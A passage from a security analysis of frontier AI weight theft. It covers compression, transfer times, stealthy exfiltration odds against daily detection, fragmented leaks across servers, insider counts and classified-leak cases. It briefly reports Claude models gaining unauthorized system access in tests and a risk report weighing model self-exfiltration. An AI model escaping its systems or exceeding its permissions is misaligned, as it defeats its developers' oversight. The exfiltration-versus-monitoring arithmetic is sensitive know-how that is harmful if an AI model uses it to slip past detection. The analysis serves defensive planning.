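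*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports typical losses of 1 to 4% at 8 and 4 bits, but some models lost much more. One 4-bit model lost 14% on a test of recognizing toxic text, and one 8-bit model lost 17% on judging movie reviews.

Reasoning is a harder test because the model writes out many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Lian and colleagues compared several compression methods on such models. Each range below runs from the worst method's result to the best.

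| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, average of six reasoning tests | 72.5% | 61.2–73.2% | 45.7–67.1% |
| 30 billion weights, the same tests | 74.8% | 74.1–77.3% | 64.4–74.7% |
| 4 billion weights, using tools over several turns (one method) | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
| 30 billion weights, the same tool test (one method) | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

Each reasoning test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and the 4-bit scores above the original are probably luck. The drop at 3 bits is clearer, especially for the smaller model. Lian and colleagues also found that compressed models often write longer reasoning. At 3 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model wrote 19 to 60% more on average. The extra computation matters much less to a thief running one copy than to a company with millions of users.

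Until recently, strong compression seemed to fail on tasks that take hours of work. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, 113 programming tasks that take an AI agent about 150 actions on average. In results published by the company Unsloth, every version of this model at 3 bits or fewer solved at most 72% as many tasks as the original. One of them scored within a point of the original on a math competition but solved only 63% as many programming tasks, so short tests can badly overstate what a compressed model can do.

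Kim then tuned the compression on records of the model's own work as an agent, whereas older methods mostly use short pieces of web text. The original solved 44 tasks, and Kim's versions solved 47 at 3.0 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2.0 bits. The 2.5-bit file takes up 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 55.6 for the original, which also includes parts for handling images. Kim tested only one model and gave each task one attempt, so the two best versions should be treated as level with the original despite their slightly higher scores. Still, the result suggests that earlier 3-bit files failed because of the method used, not because of a firm limit on compression. A capable thief could use the best method available and, if the stolen file was uncompressed, could use one published after the theft.

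Other studies of agents mostly find that 4 bits are enough, but the evidence is weaker than their summaries suggest. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant loss for four coding models at 4 bits, with files about 3.4 times smaller. But the problems were so hard that even the best uncompressed model solved only 13.9% of them. One compressed version of that model solved 10.7%, almost a quarter fewer, and the study was too small to show whether the drop was due to chance. The models also worked differently once compressed. The smallest model's correct answers without running its code fell from 17 to none, while its correct answers after running code rose from 10 to 25.

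In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights scored 81.3% at 16 bits and 80.0% when compressed to 4 bits. The compressed version was smaller and more accurate than an uncompressed model with 4 billion weights. A thief with room for only a small file would therefore do better with a compressed strong model than an uncompressed weak one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes the least favorable result for compression: Dong and colleagues found that compressing to 4 bits lowered performance by 1 to 3% on planning and tool use but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

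Even with a 15% loss in ability, a stolen frontier model would be far ahead of most alternatives. A developer that keeps the 16-bit original in one guarded store therefore protects very little if it sends 4-bit copies to its fleet.

### Models with no larger original

Several developers now train models to work at about 4 bits from the start. In quantization-aware training, software rounds the weights during training, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek release among the models published with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit weights are mainly in the "experts", which are blocks of weights that make up most of the file. The model uses only a few experts for each token. In the first two models, the parts that relate words to one another and choose the experts stay at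 higher precision. Google takes a similar approach for smaller devices, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-bit version and a phone version that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

The largest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model page *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* lists 2.8 trillion weights in the MXFP4 format. According to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, the switch to 4 bits came at the start of fine-tuning, when a developer teaches a trained model to follow instructions. At 4.25 bits per weight, the model would fill about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits. When a user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page asked for the 16-bit version, another replied that the 4-bit version might be the model itself. Moonshot may still have higher-precision files from training, but a thief would have no clear reason to prefer them.

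For a model like this, about three quarters of the protection that RAND expected from size is gone before any theft begins. But further compression also shrinks the file less. Going from 4.25 bits to 1.15 makes it less than four times smaller, compared with 14 times smaller when starting from 16 bits.

qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* compresses Kimi K3 further, to about 580 gigabytes, or 1.7 bits per weight. This version runs on one server with eight H100 chips and two terabytes of ordinary memory. qtum measured only how well it predicts text, so it is unclear how much of Kimi K3's skill at long tasks it keeps.

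### How long a transfer takes

The transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights:

| Bits per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 4 | 0.9 TB | 2 hours | 8 days |
| 1.15 | 0.26 TB | 35 minutes | 2.4 days |

Compression cuts the transfer time by the same proportion in both columns, but it helps a thief more at the slower speed. At the faster speed, a thief could take any of the three files overnight. At the slower speed, the uncompressed file takes a month, which gives the defenders many more chances to notice. In the nine days before Notion heard of the second Fireworks breach, a thief at the slower speed could have taken all of the 4-bit file but only about a quarter of the 16-bit one.

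Models may also keep growing, which would make them harder to steal. Dean forecast in 2025 that the leading model would take up 8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight by December 2026 and 10 terabytes in the spring of 2027, after which better methods would make models smaller again. Even so, moving 8 terabytes in two months takes about 12 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections provide. Storing the model at 4 bits per weight would halve the required speed.

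### A slow theft from a watched server

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who has broken into a serving node and can read the weights, while the defenders watch everything that leaves. The thief can send out only a little each day, in traffic that resembles the service's normal output. Size matters a great deal here because the theft fails if the defenders notice it before the last piece is out.

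Two formulas describe this. The number of days, T, is the compressed size divided by the amount the thief can send out per day. If the defenders have a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief succeeds with a chance of

(1 − p)^T

This is the formula for many independent copies with the roles reversed, because each extra day gives the defenders another chance, just as each extra copy gave the thief one.

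Brown and colleagues assume the same model of 1.8 trillion weights and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. By their figures, a thief could take at most 600 megabytes a day if the service sends out only text. Stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days and succeed 0.2% of the time. Compressing it 32-fold would cut the time to about 188 days and raise the success rate to 83%. The table also includes two sizes in between and a column for defenders who are ten times as likely to notice the theft.

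| Bits per weight | Days needed | Success if p is 0.1% a day | Success if p is 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% | Practically zero |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (32-fold) | 188 | 83% | 15% |

The daily chance of detection matters as much as the compression, and nobody has measured it. Brown and colleagues call their value for it highly situational. With a 1% chance of detection each day, attempts to smuggle out even the smallest file usually fail.

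The amount of outgoing traffic matters as much as compression. If each user also receives one picture a day, the thief can send out about 50 times as much data, by the paper's figures. Stealing the uncompressed model then takes 118 days and succeeds 89% of the time, and 32-fold compression raises the success rate only to 99.6%. Compression therefore makes the most difference for a service that sends out very little data, and adding pictures, voice and video to a product may help a thief more than any compression method.

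Even 188 days is a long time to stay hidden, and the developer may have released a better model by then. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the work of compressing the weights on the developer's own machines, which could expose the thief. They also acknowledge that it assumes the same chance of detection however active the thief is.

### What survives very strong compression

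A company that serves a model needs the compressed version to work well immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, using the multiple-choice exam MMLU, on which guessing scores about 25%. Their table labels the smallest files "low compression", so the bits per weight are a safer guide to the results. The last column is calculated from their scores.

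| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Share of the score above guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | 56.5 | 100% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | 70.5 | 100% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 89% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 80% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 52% |

The result at 1.15 bits stands out because models compressed to that size with a leading method, designed for models that must run immediately, scored no better than guessing. Repairing the compressed model took one billion tokens of further training, about 0.01% of what the developer had used to train the model. A model that started from random weights and got the same training scored 25.6, so the repair did not simply teach the model to pass the test.

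The larger model lost more ability, but Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one. More training might have closed much of the gap, so it is hard to tell from these tests whether large models lose more or less ability than small ones.

The 83% chance of success in the earlier calculation assumes 0.5 bits per weight, which is below anything in the table. In the nearest test, at 0.58 bits, the small model kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing. A thief who wanted to keep 95% of that margin would need 1.15 bits, which lowers the chance of success to 65% on the same assumptions. Scores on short exam questions are also weak evidence of ability on long tasks. Kim's 2-bit copy solved a quarter fewer programming tasks than the original. Skills that a developer builds with months of specialized training may not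 come back after a little retraining on general text.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how close the compressed weights were to the originals and, citing limited resources, did not test what the model could still do. There is good reason to doubt the figure. According to the theoretical limit Kim gives, the best possible 2-bit code for numbers that look like random draws from a bell curve leaves an error of about 6% of their natural variation. By the same formula, 0.1 bits leaves at least 87%, so the compressed file would contain very little of the original. Real weights have some patterns that a clever method can use, but 160-fold compression would require a great deal of patterning. The measured error could also look small simply because the weights are small numbers.

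### Many servers leaking at once

A thief who controls several servers can take a different part of the model from each. The copies in a fleet are identical, so the parts fit together as long as all the servers hold the same version in the same format. The theft takes as long as the file size divided by the servers' combined sending rate. At 10 megabits per second each, one server would need 8 days to send the 0.9-terabyte file, 25 servers would need 8 hours, and 1,000 servers would need 12 minutes. A limit on each server's sending rate therefore gets weaker as the fleet grows, unless the operator also limits the total.

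In AI 2027, a fictional but detailed scenario that forecasters published in 2025, Chinese intelligence uses an insider's login to steal a model of about three terabytes from a data center. About 25 servers each leak about 4% of the model, roughly 100 gigabytes, at less than one gigabyte per second. The whole site can send out around 100 gigabytes per second, so each server's traffic looks modest. An AI that monitors traffic detects something odd, but the active part of the theft is over in less than two hours.

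The arithmetic is right, but the theft would be fast even with one server, which could move three terabytes in 50 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Splitting the file across 25 servers means that no one machine sends an unusual amount. If all 25 sent their pieces at once, they would use a quarter of the site's capacity, which should be obvious to anyone watching the building's connection. Spread evenly over two hours, the transfer would use less than half a percent of that capacity.

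Whether fragments improve the thief's chances depends on how the defenders detect theft. Suppose the theft takes 200 days on one server, with a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The thief then has an 82% chance of success. Using 25 servers cuts the time to 8 days, which raises the chance of success to 99% if the daily chance of detection is still 0.1% for the whole operation. But if each server carries its own 0.1% daily risk of detection, the chance of success stays at 82%, because the defenders have as many chances to detect 25 servers over 8 days as one server over 200. The thief also has to break into all 25 servers, which is easy with an administrator's login but hard without one.

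Compression may well raise the risk of theft more by letting each server hold the whole model than by making the files faster to transfer. Scattered break-ins had only about a one in 2.7 million chance a year of exposing the two-terabyte example model, because no node held all of it. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about half a terabyte and fits on one server with eight H100 chips. The operator could then serve the same number of users with roughly 2,500 nodes instead of 10,000, but every node would hold the whole model. With the same one in 100,000 chance of a break-in at each node, the yearly chance of theft through scattered break-ins would be 2.5%, tens of thousands of times higher than before. If the nodes could already read the complete files from storage, though, compression would lower that risk because there would be fewer nodes to break into.

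### When size stops mattering

A file's size helps protect it from theft only if the thief has to send it over a slow connection. Dean considers closing the fast connections out of data centers the main step toward security that can stop criminal gangs and insiders. Where those connections stay open, the difference between a two-hour transfer and an eight-hour one may not matter, especially at night or on a holiday.

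File size hardly matters to a thief inside the building. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their model by assuming that the thief cannot plug in a drive. A four-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. At one gigabyte per second, copying the 3.6-terabyte file takes an hour and copying the 4-bit version takes 15 minutes. The shorter time helps an insider who is alone with a machine only briefly, but most people with permission to read the weights have longer than that. Locked ports, colleagues in the room, searches at the door or their own unwillingness stop them instead.

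Someone who has legitimately received the file does not have to get it past the developer's defenses. An uncompressed copy of Miqu would have taken the customer's employee who leaked it only about three times as long to upload as the largest compressed copy.

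## How does the risk grow with the number of people who have access?

Limits on file transfers do less to stop someone whose job involves handling the weights. The layered example assumed 500 people with access, each with a 0.002% chance a year of taking the weights. That figure was invented, but it can be compared with two published estimates. The physicist David Robert Grimes calculated how fast secrets leak from large groups, and Dean forecast how many AI company employees secretly work for a foreign state. Both estimates require a count of people, which depends on what "access" means.

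### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | How it could lead to a theft | What makes the group larger |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | Copying the weights directly | More researchers, more models under study |
| Administering the hosts | Reading the memory or disks of a machine that runs the model | More partners, each with its own on-call staff |
| Changing deployment code | Adding a few lines that send the weights elsewhere | More products, more engineers |
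| Approving access | Granting permission to an accomplice or a false account | Very little, since a few managers can serve a large fleet |
| Touching hardware | Removing a drive or attaching a device to a running server | More sites |

Adding servers at existing sites adds few people to any of these groups, while a new site adds technicians and a new partner adds administrators. The number of people who can read the files depends mostly on how the developer organizes its research, so the fleet could double in size without anyone else gaining read access.

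A total headcount doesn't show these differences. Suppose someone who can read the files has a 0.01% chance a year of stealing them, and a technician who can only touch encrypted hardware has a 0.0002% chance. If a company gave 1,000 people access, the chance of theft would be 0.7% a year with 50 readers and 950 technicians, but 9.1% with 950 readers and 50 technicians. One person can also belong to several groups. An engineer who can approve their own requests may in effect have every kind of access except physical access.

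Many more people can use a model than can reach its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it outside their assigned work to run Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could do this for several weeks, but nobody took any weights because the key only let them send requests. A count of people who could steal the model should therefore exclude these contractors, even though they could misuse it.

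An outsider who steals a login gets whatever access its owner had. RAND points out that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them. It gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, where a breach began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

The risk from stolen passwords also grows with the number of people who have access, because each one has a login worth stealing. The layered formula treated this risk as fixed by counting it under shared systems. If each account had a 0.01% chance a year of letting an outsider reach the weights, 50 accounts would add a yearly risk of 0.5% and 1,000 accounts would add 9.5%, even if every employee were honest.

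### A model of how secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. The model assumes that N people know the secret, that each has the same small chance p of revealing it in a given year, and that a single leak is enough to expose it. If N stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is

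L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where exp means e raised to the power in the brackets. The part 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, and is the same formula as for independent copies. Grimes treats this chance as the average number of leaks a year and assumes that leaks happen at random times.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

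| Secret | People assumed to know | Years kept | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest estimate is about 60 times the lowest. The next table applies both estimates to a small and a large group of people with access to the weights.

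| People with access | One year, lowest p | One year, highest p | Five years, lowest p | Five years, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 2.0% | 66% |

Cutting the group from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk by a factor of 11 to 20. But the uncertainty about p matters more, since a group of 50 with the highest p poses more risk than a group of 1,000 with the lowest.

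The original paper wrongly applied this formula even when the number of people changed over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the fixed yearly rate with a sum over the changing rate, and left the formula for constant N unchanged. By the corrected method, a company where the number of people with access grew steadily from 50 to 1,000 over five years would have a 1.1% to 45% chance of a leak. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the corrected model with the lowest p from the first paper, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

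### Whistleblowers and thieves

Grimes's estimates of p have two biases that work in opposite directions, and the paper acknowledges both. One is that all three secrets leaked, which probably makes p too high. If, for every program like PRISM that leaked within six years, nine similar ones did not, each would have had about a 10% chance of leaking in that time instead of 50%, and p would be about a seventh of the lowest estimate.

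However, Grimes deliberately overstated how many people knew. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom had probably never heard of the program. For the FBI, he counted all the forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the center of the scandal. If only those 28 had known, p would be about 0.4% a year, or 18 times the highest estimate. Grimes chose the larger figure partly because the complaints concerned the whole department.

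The formula also understates the risk for large groups, because it uses a yearly chance as if it were an average number of leaks. A chance cannot be more than 1, so the average in the model never exceeds one leak a year, and the calculated chance of a leak in a single year cannot exceed 63%, however many people know. At the highest p, 100,000 people would produce about 24 leaks a year, so at least one would be practically certain. The error is small for the groups in the table. For 1,000 people at the highest p, the ordinary formula for independent risks gives 22% in the first year instead of 20%.

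A more serious problem for estimating theft is that people who wanted to expose wrongdoing revealed all three secrets. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's problems, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors. An employee who thought an AI model was dangerous would have good reason to publish documents about it, but little reason to publish the weights, because that would spread the danger. Nobody in the three cases acted for money or under threat, the motives a spy agency would use.

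A thief has to get a very large file past the company's defenses, whereas a whistleblower can do great damage with a few pages. Former staff also can't memorize the weights the way a former conspirator remembers a secret, so they no longer count toward N once the company cancels their permissions. At SL3, RAND recommends that permissions expire unless renewed.

For these reasons, Grimes's range is at best a rough guide to theft. The invented 0.002% a year is within it, about five times the lowest estimate and a twelfth of the highest. Using the lowest estimate for the 500 people in the layered example would reduce the fleet's total exposure from 5.0% to 4.2% a year, and using the highest would raise it to 15%.

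### How many employees might be spies?

Dean's forecast, written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario, is much more worrying. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of privileged employees at the leading US company are compromised, meaning that they pass sensitive information to the other side as spies or under coercion. The assumed share rises to 1% in 2026. Dean calls the starting figure roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. One wartime project is a weak basis for a forecast about companies, though it is hard to think of a much better one.

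Dean's figure of about 1,000 employees who could work with weights and the forecast's 0.5% describe different groups, so multiplying them does not show that five of those employees were spies. The forecast's percentage applies to privileged employees, meaning those with authorized access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes (a few pages of text) of research secrets from the past 30 days. Some of these people may be unable to read the weights, and some administrators who can read them may know little about the research.

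Dean's forecast also differs from Grimes's p in that it gives the share of staff who are compromised at a given moment, while p is the chance that a person leaks during a year. If spies stay in place for five years on average, 0.1% of staff must be newly compromised each year to keep the share at 0.5%. That is about four times Grimes's highest p and nearly 250 times the lowest. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a model built from public scandals would miss spies who stay hidden.

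A compromised employee also has to succeed in taking the weights. Suppose 0.5% of the people with access are compromised and each has a 10% chance a year of getting a usable copy out. The chance of theft would be 39% a year with 1,000 people and 2.5% with 50. The 10% is a guess, and it would be much lower if compromised employees could reach the model only through an interface that does not release the weights.

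### The argument over numbers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts this number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Of the 32 experts, 14 were staff at leading AI companies and two were specialists in insider threats, but RAND does not link the opinions to these groups.

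The next table uses the shares Dean assumed to show how likely a group is to include at least one compromised person, if each person is compromised independently.

| People with access | If 0.5% are compromised | If 1% are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

This supports the experts who wanted very small groups, since cutting access from 1,000 people to 200 still leaves the company more likely than not to have a spy among them. Even a group of 20 is not safe. A spy agency might also respond by concentrating on the people who remain, which would raise the share compromised. Dean expects this extra effort and the company's tighter screening to roughly cancel out. In the forecast, the leading companies cut privileged staff to between 100 and 300 during 2027, partly because AI takes over more of the research.

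The main argument against giving only a small group access to the weights is that it slows down the work. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if fewer employees have access, some will find it harder to contribute, and if a company also divides up its research secrets, fewer people will look at each problem. Brundage thinks requiring a government security clearance for everyone is not viable, because leading American AI companies depend on many non-citizens. No company could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor.

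Yet Brundage agrees with RAND that most uses of a model need no direct access to its weights, so he thinks the weights can be protected. RAND expects interfaces that block direct access to considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. The experts may therefore disagree less than it seems, since it is much easier to let only 20 people copy the weights than to let only 20 run experiments on the model.

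For SL3, RAND recommends a separate limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people could run their own programs on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies. RAND's recommendations for SL2 are far looser and allow access for the whole relevant development team.

In a large fleet, it is harder to keep the number of administrators small than the number of researchers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one administrator on duty at all times takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If ten partners each had their own team with full control of the machines, that would be 50 people, before counting anyone at the developer. A single central team could cover all ten, but the partners would have to give up control of their own hardware or use machines whose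 memory the partners' administrators cannot read. A limit in the low tens may therefore be realistic for people who can read the weight files, but not for people who administer the hosts.

### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI was already restricting internal access in 2024, when its o1 model was new. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, describes "information tenting", which lets employees work on or discuss a project only if they have clearance for it. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, partly to protect weights. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, the problem Brundage warned of.

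Some OpenAI employees still thought that too many people could see too much. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights. One of the sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

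So the complaints are not evidence that thousands of people could read OpenAI's weights. Broad access to code still adds risk, because an insider who can study the serving software is more likely to find a way around its protections. Being able to change that software is more dangerous, but a company can restrict changes much more tightly than reading, for instance by requiring a second person to approve each change.

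In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who want tighter controls on what employees can access. The charge concerns conversations, not weights, and no court has tested it yet. If it is true, the case fits Dean's account of foreign recruitment better than Grimes's account of people who speak out.

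Anthropic has said more about the threats it wants to stop than about how many people have access. The third version of its safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That makes sense for access approvals, since a senior person may be able to overrule everyone else. No leading developer appears to have published how many people have each kind of access, so outsiders cannot tell whether any is close to RAND's limits.

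### Should AI agents count as staff?

AI agents now do work that used to require an employee with access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) said that the company was using Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security, with and without human operators. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible, and the possibilities it considered included a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.6.

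Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat AI models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He recommends giving each model an identity and limited privileges, recording its actions, and enforcing the limits with software that the model cannot change. He is writing about companies that use AI in general, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that maintains a serving fleet.

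Agents can go beyond their permissions, as recent incidents show. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error had given them access to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which would mean about one incident for every 47,000. But the office also asked which models and tests those runs covered, and whether there were other incidents. Until Anthropic answers, the rate can't be applied to agents doing ordinary work. The office also asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach, which would matter more for weight theft than the number of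 agents.

Agents should therefore count, but not one by one like people. A thousand agents that run the same model under the same account share the model's flaws, so in the layered formula they resemble a shared system more than a thousand independent employees. Giving the first agent permission to read the weights may add much more risk than starting another 999 with the same permission. Each additional agent still adds some risk, because it reads different messages and files, and an attacker could have planted instructions in any of them.

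It is more useful to count the separate accounts that agents use and sort them by the same five kinds of access as people. RAND already recommends at SL2 that security teams track the permissions of services and processes as well as individuals. If a company replaced 900 researchers with agents that shared one account, its headcount would fall by 900, but anyone who took over that account could still read every file the researchers could.

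## What do leaks of classified intelligence show about broad access?

AI companies don't disclose how many people can read their weights, but the US government counts the people who hold security clearances, and there are millions. Three people with clearances, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, passed large amounts of classified material to outsiders. "Broad access" can mean that many people can open a given file or that one person can open many files, and their cases help distinguish the two.

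### Holding a clearance and opening a file

A security clearance records a decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level, but it doesn't by itself give access to any file. To read one, the person also needs a briefing on the rules, an account on the right network, permission for the folder and, officially, a need to know the contents for work. The figures below come from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies.

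| Condition | People who met it on October 1, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Eligible for access at any level | 4,243,937 |
| Eligible and briefed into access | 2,949,756 |
| Briefed into access at the top-secret level | 1,251,958 |
| Has an account on the network that holds the file | Not published |
| Has permission to open the file | Not published |

Nearly 1.3 million people had therefore passed the checks but could not read anything classified. Some of them support the military and might need access at short notice.

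GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, gives a later total of 5.4 million for October 2022. That total is not directly comparable because it also includes people eligible for sensitive jobs. GAO tested 305 of the statistics that seven agencies report about clearances and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete, so the official counts may be much less accurate than they appear.

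The last row of the table corresponds to H in the layered formula, the number of people who could take the weights. The number in the first row can be thousands of times larger, so "millions of people had access" is nearly always an exaggeration.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad when she began copying files in the winter of 2009 to 2010. She used SIPRNet, a network that the Defense and State Departments shared for material classified up to the secret level. Agencies had widened access to such networks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that analysts could connect information held in different places. Press estimates of how many people could use SIPRNet ranged from about half a million to three million, and no official count seems to have appeared.

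Chelsea Manning took about 250,000 diplomatic cables, nearly 500,000 reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and more than 700 files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. At her court-martial in 2013, she described burning the war reports to disc and taking them home on a memory card while on leave. Investigators testified that she had fetched the cables with Wget, a free program that downloads pages automatically. The download took weeks at most, while reading the cables at one a minute for eight hours a day would have taken about two years of working days. A simple alert on downloads per person could have caught her, however many people used the network.

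Chelsea Manning's supervisors had recorded outbursts and signs of distress for months but left her access in place. The Army learned of the leak from a hacker she had confided in.

Snowden had a much rarer kind of access. He worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), with system administrator rights. The NSA had only about 1,000 administrators, according to its director at the time, Keith Alexander. Snowden took about 1.5 million files between August 2012 and May 2013, or more than 5,000 a day on average, according to an official estimate reported by Packet Storm. Journalists published only a small share of them. The security company Sophos writes that he also talked colleagues into giving him their passwords, which Snowden has denied.

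The missed warnings in his case are harder to establish. Press reports in 2013 described a critical note from a former supervisor at the CIA, but the CIA denied having suspected him of trying to open files without permission. Officials also told reporters that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the newest software for monitoring employees' activity on the network. If so, the NSA lost the files through a site that lacked a defense already working at other sites. A thief seeking model weights can similarly look for the least protected site that holds a copy.

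Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He held a top-secret clearance, as did more than a million others, though far fewer had a computer account like his. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared secrets with friends on Discord, a chat service, first by typing out passages and later by photographing printed pages at home. The Washington Times (2023) reports that investigators accused him of sharing more than 40 images, while MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* refers to hundreds of documents. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

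Teixeira's superiors had told him more than once to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job, but The Washington Times notes that the Air Force found no evidence that they knew about his posts. Several members of his unit knew more but kept quiet because they feared that security officials might "overreact", according to CBS News. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

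In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, on charges of trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. According to the charges, he copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and carried the pages out in his clothes.

### How often do cleared people become spies?

Famous cases are poor evidence of how common such betrayals are, because nobody writes about the millions of people who kept their secrets. The best public long-term record is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for a Defense Department research center. It covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offenses in that period, including leakers such as Manning and Snowden as well as spies for foreign states.

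Of the 209 people, 138 are known to have held a clearance when they began. Each rate in the table is the number of these 138 in that period, divided by the period's length in years and by the number of cleared people, assumed to be 4 million throughout.

| Period in which the offense began | Years | Offenders with a clearance | New offenders a year | Rate per million cleared people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
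| 1947–1979 | 33 | 51 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 26 | 37 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Whole period | 69 | 138 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The assumption of 4 million cleared people is the weakest part of the estimate. The government has collected such totals only since 2010, and they have varied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives 4.9 million for 2012 and suggests that the number may have been higher at times during the Cold War. The long-run rate would be 0.67 per million with 3 million cleared people and 0.4 per million with 5 million, so this uncertainty is fairly small.

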